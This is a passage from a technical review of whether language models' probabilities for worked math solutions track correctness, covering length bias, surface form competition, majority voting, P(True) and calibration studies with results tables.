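| Qwen3-32B | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.667 | 0.775 |
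| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.508 | 0.628 |
| Average | 0.528 | 0.659 |

For four of the five models, the score was useless for choosing between responses to the same question, although it gave some indication of which questions the model could answer. Increasing the size of Qwen3 from 8 to 32 billion parameters made no visible difference. Two of the three other scores did clearly better at this task, each averaging about 0.615, but they measure confidence by something other than the probability of the solution.

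Part of the gap between the columns comes from the choice of questions. The same-question measure can use only questions with both correct and wrong responses. The other measure also includes questions that a model always or never gets right, which are the easiest to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues restricted both measures to the same questions, the gap narrowed, but it remained for this score.

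The exception, Gemma 4 E4B, was also the least accurate of the five, at 62.1% with a majority vote over 256 responses. The most accurate, Gemma 4 26B-A4B at 91.4%, had the lowest figure in both columns. Zenn and Geiping found the opposite trend, with a stronger relation between probability and correctness when accuracy was higher. Five models are too few to establish a reverse trend, but these results give no reason to expect probability to become a better guide to correctness as models improve.

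A useful probability score may not reflect the reasoning in a solution. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) chose among ten candidate solutions by mean log-probability and similar scores. For most models and benchmarks, accuracy changed little even when the scoring model could not see the earlier steps of a solution.

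## Why a solution's probability and its correctness come apart

Several things besides correctness affect how probable a solution is, such as how many other ways the model could have worded it, how long it is, and what the training text contained. Researchers have used each of these to explain why the most probable solution is often wrong. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and much of it comes from multiple-choice questions or translation rather than worked mathematics.

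### Many wordings of one answer

The probability of a solution $s$ with final answer $a$ and reasoning $r$ is a product of two factors:

$$P(s \mid x) = P(a \mid x) \times P(r \mid x, a)$$

Only the first factor depends on which answer the model favours. The second is the probability of one particular text, given that answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and a wrong answer has probability 0.3, spread evenly over 100. Each correct solution then has probability 0.0006, and each solution with that wrong answer has probability 0.003, five times as much. Of 40 sampled candidates, about 12 would have the wrong answer, and sample-and-rank would return one of them, whereas a majority vote would usually pick the correct answer.

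The example works only because correct solutions vary more than wrong ones. If there are more ways to go wrong than to go right, the same arithmetic favours correct solutions. Averaging the log-probability over all solutions that reach answer $a$ makes the condition exact:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log P(s \mid x) \mid a] = \log P(a \mid x) - H(r \mid x, a)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reasoning, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If all wordings are equally likely, $H$ is the logarithm of their number. Someone could test this explanation by sampling many solutions to the same problem at a temperature of 1 and comparing the entropies for correct and wrong answers. No one seems to have published that comparison for worked mathematics.

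Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had GPT-2 and GPT-3 models answer multiple-choice questions with short answers by picking the most probable option. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. A wrong option that is a common word, such as "puddle", can then receive a higher probability than the rarer phrase, an effect they called surface form competition.

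Their remedy divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic string such as "? the answer is:", so that rare phrases are not at a disadvantage. On CommonsenseQA, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% for the largest GPT-3 model and from 33.2% to 44.7% for the smallest.

To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test about causes and effects. Normally, a model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores "the bar closed" after each reason, so the scored string is the same for both options. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered that option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 in the reversed one.

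They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability did poorly, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Reversing the questions raised accuracy for four of the eight models and lowered it for three, for an average gain of 0.7 points. Dividing by the generic probability gained 2.9 points on the original questions. The reversed questions are less naturally phrased, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

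Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, calculated an upper limit on how often competition could change a model's answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of those strings meant "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of their answers on each of three benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA.

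But for two models trained only to predict text, accuracy on CommonsenseQA tended to fall as the total probability on the listed options rose, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. The bound is also not useful for worked solutions, because a few dozen candidates hold only a tiny share of the total probability.

### Length

Each token multiplies a solution's probability by a number below 1. If every token has probability 0.9, a 150-token solution is $0.9^{-50} \approx 194$ times less probable than a 100-token one. To be equally probable, the longer solution would need an average token probability of 0.932. Yet its extra 50 tokens might be a check of the result, which would make it more trustworthy.

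Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fitted straight lines relating confidence scores to output length for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and GSM8K. As outputs got longer, confidence based on the full probability fell, but confidence based on length-normalised probability rose, so dividing by length reversed the bias. A likely reason for the rise is that long texts repeat names, numbers and phrases, and these repeats are easy to predict.

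On GSM8K, accuracy also fell with length, probably because harder problems need more steps. Penalising long solutions is therefore partly justified when comparing solutions to different problems. To account for this, Vashurin and colleagues correct the score by subtracting the fitted effect of length on it and adding back the effect of length on accuracy, which they estimate from examples with known answers.

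*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) warns that many automatic measures of correctness, such as word overlap with a reference answer, depend on the length of the response. A confidence score can then seem to predict correctness because the score and the measure both depend on length. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem avoids this.

Vashurin and colleagues did not test whether longer solutions to the same problem are also less often correct. Talwar and colleagues' results hint that the full probability penalises long candidates too heavily. Ranking by the mean log-probability never did worse than ranking by the total, although the two tied or nearly tied in four of six comparisons.

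### One slip among many tokens

A single wrong digit can ruin a solution, but an average hardly registers it. Take 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, again as an illustration, and replace one of them with a slip of probability 0.1. The geometric mean becomes

$$0.9 \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{1/100} \approx 0.880$$

so it falls by only 0.02. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, it would fall from 0.900 to 0.898. Ten slightly unusual words, with probability 0.72 instead of 0.9, lower the score about as much as the slip does. The full product drops by a factor of 9, but 21 extra tokens at 0.9 have the same effect, so a correct solution that is one sentence longer can rank below the flawed one.

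The dilution explanation works only if the slip itself is improbable. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check this in *Cliff Tokens*. They took one solution per problem from each of seven small models, using problems from MATH500, AIME 2025 and GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems. After each token, they had the model complete the solution 64 times and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. A cliff token is one where this success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B factored 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. The first 7 should be a 3, and most continuations after it failed.

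Cliff tokens contribute to failure. When Ko and colleagues restarted wrong GSM1K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B just before the first cliff token, 60% of the new attempts were correct, compared with 23% when they restarted just after it.

The table groups each model's cliff tokens by the probability the model assigned them and gives the percentage in each group. Near-certain tokens had a probability above 0.99.

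| Model | Near-certain top choice | Less certain top choice | Not the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8 | 41.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0 | 28.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 52.8 |

Tokens that were not the model's top choice made up only 3.1% of all tokens from Qwen3-8B and 4.8% from Llama-3.1-8B, but they caused a far larger share of the damage. Dilution can therefore hide many errors. But it cannot explain the near-certain cliff tokens, which were almost half of all cliff tokens for Qwen3-8B, because they had no low probability for the average to hide. The near-certain share was also higher in the larger models of both families, so dilution may matter less as models grow.

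A cliff token may be the mistake itself or may lead the model toward a later one, and 32.4% of the solutions with at least one cliff token still ended in the correct answer. Similarly, *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) reports that in 100 wrong solutions to MATH problems, the tokens after which a solution almost never recovers were often not the ones human annotators marked as the error. Once a solution has gone wrong, the visible error can be a highly probable next step, so even a score based only on the least probable token would miss it.

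### What next-token training optimises

Pre-training adjusts a model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of its training text. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is correct. If 70% of the published solutions to a puzzle made the same error, a model that had learned the text perfectly would write that error 70% of the time. To show that this happens in practice, researchers would have to find wrong solutions to which a model assigns high probability and count how often the same errors occur in its training text.

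Training only on correct solutions removes the bad examples, but another problem may remain. Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Generate & Rank*, argue that a small mistake rarely matters in ordinary prose but ruins a mathematical expression, and that likelihood training does not explicitly teach a model to distinguish a correct expression from a slightly altered, incorrect one. For example, if 12 workers finish a project in 25 days, finishing it in 20 days takes 25 × 12 / 20 = 15 workers. Swapping the 12 and the 20 changes only two tokens but gives a wrong answer.

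The loss on a correct token depends only on that token's probability. If it is 0.6, the loss is $-\log 0.6$, whether one near miss has the other 0.4 or a thousand absurd tokens share it. Training still puts some pressure on near misses. With softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, so each training step pushes hardest against the most probable wrong token. Shen and colleagues' argument therefore shows that likelihood training is indirect, but whether it is too weak has to be measured.

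Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on 6,615 four-option grade-school science questions with their correct answers. On new questions, the correct answers became more probable, but plausible wrong ones became barely less probable. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.3%. They then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers alone and scored each option by the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two copies, which raised accuracy to 81.2%. Training the second copy on wrong answers to the same question helped more than training it on unrelated text.

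The result supports Shen and colleagues, but part of the gain may come from cancelling the effect of rare wording. Subtracting one log-likelihood from another does this, as does the division used by Holtzman and colleagues. Even training the second copy on irrelevant sentences from another benchmark raised accuracy to about 70%. A test on mathematics would track the probability of near-miss solutions while a model trains on correct ones. The argument applies less to reinforcement learning, because it can lower the probability of a model's own wrong attempts.

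### The single most probable text

The texts a model usually writes can look different from its most probable text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with repeated random draws in which outcome A has a probability of 0.8. The most probable sequence of 100 draws is all As, but its probability is only about two in ten billion. Nearly all sequences that occur contain about 80 As. Each of these is far less probable than the all-A sequence, but there are vastly more of them.

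The best-known demonstration comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten beams scored 30.3. Beam search did well partly because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

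Much of this was due to the length effect. On the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could also run exact search with length normalisation, normalisation raised its score from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They saw the remaining gap as a sign that normalisation does not fix the underlying fault in the model.

An empty response can also be the most probable one in later language models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that the most probable response of LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

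They also showed that a perfect model could behave this way. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contains one of ten bad texts instead. Each bad text has probability $\varepsilon/10$ and each good one $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$, so a bad text is the most probable output unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. With only 20 good texts, the threshold would be one third. The example is an extreme case of the wording effect, because the probability of good texts is spread over far more wordings than that of bad texts.

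Scattered errors have the opposite effect. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable story has none. Scattered arithmetic slips resemble these misspellings, while a common misconception resembles the repeated bad text. This may be why lowering the temperature helps base models but searching for the most probable solution is unreliable.

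This has little bearing on sample-and-rank with a few dozen candidates, because an empty response with a probability of one in a billion would almost never be among them. The danger is greater for methods that search or train for high probability, such as the power-distribution training that left one of Talwar and colleagues' models writing far too briefly. To find out how far the problem extends in mathematics, someone would have to find the most probable complete solutions by exact search and check them.

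### Fine-tuning and overconfidence

Fine-tuning on correct answers can make a model assign too much probability to its most likely answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems with the cross-entropy loss and tested it on 500 others. The model answered directly, without reasoning. The table shows coverage in per cent.

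| Passes over the training data | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

More training improved single answers but reduced coverage with many samples, which Cobbe and colleagues had also observed. Chen and colleagues explain this with an example of two invented models and two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, so its coverage is 50% with any number of samples. The other solves each problem in 10% of samples, so its coverage reaches 52% with seven samples.

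Their measurements fit this account. The probability of the model's greedy answer rose with each pass over the data, and by the end few of its highly confident answers were correct. Sampling such a model again mostly produces the same wrong answer.

They also changed the loss to $-\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct text. This is the negative log of the chance that the text appears at least once in $N$ samples. With $N = 64$, an example whose correct text already has a probability of 0.1 gets less than 1% of its usual weight in training, so training does little to raise that probability further.

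The harm was much smaller when the training solutions included step-by-step reasoning. Coverage with 64 samples rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then fell slightly to 60.9% after five. The modified loss raised coverage after five passes to 64.3% but lowered single-sample accuracy from 9.9% to 7.8%. Chen and colleagues estimated the total probability of the model's most probable answer by sampling, and found that it rose only slightly during ordinary training.

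This kind of overconfidence harms calibration and coverage, but it doesn't necessarily harm the order in which a model ranks its answers. For MATH problems that the model answered directly, Chen and colleagues measured how often the answer at each probability rank was correct. Accuracy fell with rank, at least approximately. Those answers contained no reasoning, so wording and length could have little effect on the ranking. The result is an average for one fine-tuned model, but it suggests that much of the difficulty in ranking worked solutions comes from the text around the answer.

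## Calibration of final answers after summing over solutions

Adding up the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer gives the model's probability for that answer, $P(a \mid x)$, which does not depend on the wording or length of any one solution. There are far too many possible solutions to compute this sum exactly, but majority voting estimates it by sampling.

### Majority voting as a sampling estimate

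If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the final answers of $N$ candidates, the share of votes for an answer $a$ is

$$\hat{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Each candidate reaches $a$ with probability $P(a \mid x)$, so the expected share of candidates that reach $a$ equals that probability. With $N$ candidates, the standard error of the share is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. For an answer with a probability of 60% and 40 candidates, it is about 0.08, so a share of 50% or 70% would be unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many candidates. The vote returns the answer with the largest share, which need not be more than half.

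Wang and colleagues call this marginalising over the reasoning, the standard term for summing out a variable that is not of interest. Sampling already produces each solution in proportion to its probability, so weighting the votes by probability counts that probability twice. Such weighting did not help in their experiments.

The estimate applies to the temperature used for sampling. Lowering the temperature usually gives the top answer a larger share of the votes, even though the model itself has not changed. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that setting the temperature by a fixed rule of thumb gives systematically miscalibrated confidence.

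Voting improves accuracy if correct solutions agree with each other more than wrong ones do, as Wang and colleagues hypothesized. One of their GSM8K examples concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. PaLM-540B's greedy solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 miles in different ways, one by subtracting the first 20 and last 15 miles from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

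The table shows their 2022 results in per cent, with greedy decoding first and a majority vote over 40 candidates second. LaMDA-137B is another Google model, and code-davinci-002 is a later OpenAI model than code-davinci-001.

| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 51.4 → 55.7 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 57.9 → 63.1 |
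| code-davinci-001 | 14.6 → 23.4 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 46.6 → 54.9 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 79.0 → 80.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 79.0 → 81.5 |

Every model except UL2-20B gained more on GSM8K than on the two commonsense benchmarks, probably because wrong answers on GSM8K are spread over many different numbers. A correct answer with 30% of the probability wins the vote if no wrong number has more, whereas on a yes-no question it needs over 50%. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the two strongest models gained less on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, than on StrategyQA, which has two.

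Most of the gain came from the first 5 or 10 candidates. Other ways of producing several answers helped less. LaMDA-137B scored 19.2% on GSM8K with a vote over greedy solutions from 40 orderings of the prompt's worked examples, compared with 27.7% for ordinary sampling.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of candidates agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. This correlation across questions does not establish that the share is calibrated.

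### Multiple-choice questions and P(True)

With multiple-choice questions, the sum is unnecessary if the model answers with a letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied this with four Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The prompt labeled the options (A), (B) and so on, and the model's probability for each letter served as its probability for that answer.

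In this format, the largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on several harder sets, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably related across BIG-Bench tasks, so the model could be well calibrated on tasks it did badly on.

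Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibration if the model could not see the options, because different wordings of an answer would then split its probability. Even with visible options, replacing the last one with "none of the above" greatly reduced accuracy and calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. Comparing concrete options is apparently easier for a model than judging whether all of them are wrong.

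Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model judge one answer at a time. They gave it a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A)". They tested this on BIG-Bench, using the correct option and one random wrong option for each question. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

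They also briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions appeared badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

P(True) can also score a model's own answers, including full GSM8K solutions, but this was harder. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. A model may rate its own mistakes as more plausible than random wrong options. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

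Including 20 solved examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC. Showing the model five sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them clearly improved its judgements of short answers, but helped less with GSM8K solutions and computer programs. This resembles voting, except that the model can weigh the answers itself.

With these prompts, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. But this comparison used one random answer per question, so it does not measure how well P(True) separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues later found that a similar self-rating score had only a modest ability to do this.

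Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. A model trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On GSM8K, its AUROC for distinguishing questions it could usually answer from the rest was only 0.624. Adding training on arithmetic, story completion and programming raised this to 0.752, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K. P(IK) may help decide whether to trust a model on a problem, but it can't be used to choose among the model's solutions because it gives only one number per question.

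### Why training on text could calibrate answers

Kadavath and colleagues got calibrated answers on multiple-choice questions, where a model can answer with one letter. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether models are also calibrated when they write answers freely and texts with the same answer are grouped together. They define a collapsing function $B$, which maps each text to the answer it gives. For mathematics, $B$ extracts the final answer and standardises its notation. For trivia questions, another language model decides whether two responses mean the same thing.

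The model's confidence on a question is then the probability of its most likely answer. The model is calibrated if that confidence matches how often the answer is correct. This definition doesn't constrain the probability of the second most likely answer.

Their explanation for why a base model might meet this condition starts from its training loss. Suppose that on some group of questions the top answer has a probability of 70% but matches the reference text only 60% of the time. One could lower the top answer's probability to 60% by multiplying the probability of every text that gives it by 6/7 and that of every other text by 4/3. The loss then rises by $\log(7/6) = 0.154$ on 60% of the questions and falls by $\log(4/3) = 0.288$ on the other 40%. The average change is

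$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

so the miscalibrated model has missed an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A model is perfectly calibrated in the above sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, which changes the weight of the top answer according to the model's confidence in it, can lower its expected loss. The proof covers every model, every collapsing function and every distribution of questions. In a quantitative version, a calibration error of $c$ means that the loss could fall by at least $2c^2$, which is 0.02 in the example.

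The remaining difficulty is that a language model has no dial for the probability of an answer. It can only change the probability of the next token. Let $g(t)$ be the chance that a text will end in the top answer if the next token is $t$. To multiply the weight of the top answer by a factor $r$ relative to all others, the model has to use new next-token probabilities

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,\big[1 - (1-r)\,g(t)\big]$$

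In the example, $r$ is $(6/7)/(4/3) \approx 0.64$. A token that commits the text to the top answer has its weight multiplied by 0.64, and one that rules this answer out keeps its weight. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. This adjustment therefore requires an estimate, starting with the first token, of which answer the text will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, given those estimates, a small circuit added to the model can make the adjustment.

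That second proof is about what a network can represent, not what it learns in training. The rest of the argument is conjecture. It assumes that training a base model finds every easily learned improvement, though the only proof is of a weaker statement about families of neural networks. It also assumes that adjustments that are simple to represent are easy to learn. If this improvement were hard to learn, training could plausibly miss it, because it reduces the loss by only 0.023 in the example. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a loss of 10.5, about 460 times as large.

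The conjecture is that a base model has calibrated answers if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer. One can check this condition without an answer key, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A model can plausibly predict its own answers about the capital of France, but it usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem before working through the steps, which is why the steps are useful.

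"Correct" in this argument means matching the reference text, and the loss is computed on the training texts. If most of those repeat a misconception, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration against the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a benchmark where calibration might fail for this reason. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on it, but the model was shown the answer options.

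### Tests with short answers and worked solutions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly synthetic problems modelled on MATH). Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to respond with a word or number, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and compared the share of responses that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was correct.

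On all four datasets, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers, including models with less than a billion parameters. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. But models are poor at mathematics without reasoning steps, as Cobbe and colleagues had found on GSM8K, so a calibrated base model will mostly give wrong answers with low confidence.

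Base models became miscalibrated and underconfident on both mathematics datasets when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, but its share of the votes was much lower than its accuracy. For example, if a model gave the right answer in 60% of its solutions to nearly every problem, its confidence would be 60% but the accuracy of its majority vote would be close to 100%. This miscalibration is harmless for someone who only wants the right answer.

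Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually by being overconfident. With step-by-step reasoning, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The table shows the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Response style | 4B, base | 8B, base | 14B, base | 4B, post-trained | 8B, post-trained | 14B, post-trained |
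|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| One sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The base models' calibration errors were roughly ten times as large with reasoning as without. An error near 0.95 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong, so the post-trained models may have had trouble with the short format itself. With step-by-step reasoning, the usual way to use such models for mathematics, all three post-trained models had smaller errors than their base versions.

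Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of post-training worsens calibration. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pre-training and preference optimisation does not. In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, they write that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically break this calibration", which is a broader claim than the comparison supports.

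*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar contrast for decision-making tasks. RLVR improved performance more than fine-tuning on examples did, but made models extremely overconfident. The study measured confidence from the probability of the tokens that state the decision. The chain of reasoning before these tokens has already settled the decision, so their probability can be close to 1 even when another sampled chain would have led to a different decision.

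Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the conjecture more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor for all five models when they reasoned step by step, and for the smallest model when it answered in one sentence. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of the correlation comes from the difference between answering with and without reasoning, so another effect of reasoning could also have produced it.

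### Agreement measures compared

The share of the top answer is not the only way to turn a set of votes into a confidence. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two alternatives. If $\hat{p}_1 \geq \hat{p}_2 \geq \dots \geq \hat{p}_m$ are the shares of the $m$ different answers in the sample, the three measures are

$$\text{agreement} = \hat{p}_1, \qquad \text{first–second distance} = \hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2, \qquad \text{entropy measure} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i \log \hat{p}_i$$

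The agreement, distance and entropy measures differ in how they treat votes for other answers. Suppose 20 of 40 candidates give one answer. If the other 20 all give a second answer, agreement is 0.5 and the other two measures are 0. If the other 20 give 20 different answers, agreement is still 0.5, but the distance is 0.475 and the entropy measure is 0.28. Only agreement directly estimates a probability that the model assigns to an answer. The other two are scores between 0 and 1 that may not match the success rate.

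Lyu and colleagues sampled 40 candidates per question at a temperature of 0.4, on nine datasets that included GSM8K and StrategyQA. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) averaged over the datasets and five prompt styles. The last column shows the best competing method they ran on each model.

| Model | Agreement | First–second distance | Entropy measure | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
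| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179, P(True) with eight examples |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271, confidence stated in words |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154, confidence stated in words |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252, length-normalised probability |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324, length-normalised probability |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384, length-normalised probability |

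All three measures beat the alternatives on average. For all three open models in the table, length-normalised probability had a Brier score no better than the 0.25 obtained by always reporting a confidence of 0.5. Agreement takes more compute, however, because it needs many candidates and length-normalised probability needs only one. Three to five candidates improved the Brier score considerably, and the gains levelled off after 15 to 20. Very small samples overstate confidence, because agreement is always 1 with one candidate and at least 0.5 with two.

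Agreement was the best measure for Codex and the open base models, while the other two were slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback caused this difference, but they had no pair of models that differed only in that training. Their suspicion is consistent with the fact that the first–second distance can never exceed agreement. It therefore helps when agreement is too high, as one would expect with overconfident models.

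Some of these results seem to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues report that reasoning before the answer improves calibration, and that larger LLaMA models are better calibrated. But their main measure was the Brier score, which also improves when outcomes are less uncertain. Suppose a model has 0.5 confidence without reasoning and is right half the time, but has 0.7 confidence with reasoning and is right 98% of the time. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.28, while its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.098. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model. The temperatures also differed. Sampling at 0.4 rather than 1 raises agreement between samples, which would partly offset the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models.

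The two studies agree on the effect of post-training. Mistral-7B's score for agreement worsened from 0.183 to 0.216 in the instruction-tuned version, although this too could partly reflect a change in accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether agreement can detect wrong answers. They chose a threshold on one set of questions, then treated answers below it as wrong on another set. On GSM8K, all three measures detected wrong answers far better than the confidence that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave in words. A program could use these measures to decide which questions to pass to a person, but they do not supply better answers.

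### When a wrong answer has the most votes

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the probability and the right answer 30%, with the rest spread over many other answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time. If ties are broken at random, a majority vote is right about 13% of the time with 40 candidates and 4% with 100, and its chance of being right goes to zero as the number of candidates grows. This happens because the vote can be right only through sampling error, which shrinks as candidates are added.

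Better calibration would not change the outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated model's top answer is wrong on 55% of the questions where that answer has a probability of 45%, and this question may be one of them. Agreement would correctly indicate that the top answer is doubtful, but not which of the other answers is right.

Even so, about 12 of 40 candidates in this example would be correct, and the chance that none is correct is less than one in a million. Counting answers favours the wrong answer, so a program needs a scorer that judges the content of each solution to pick a correct one.

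## The first trained verifiers for mathematics and the reasons given for them

Chatbots and storytelling programs sampled several texts and returned the best one before mathematics programs did. A 2020 Google chatbot chose the text with the highest probability under its own model, and later systems learned from human judgements which text to choose. In 2021, two groups working on mathematics replaced those judgements with an automatic check of the final answer.

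### From probable replies to preferred ones

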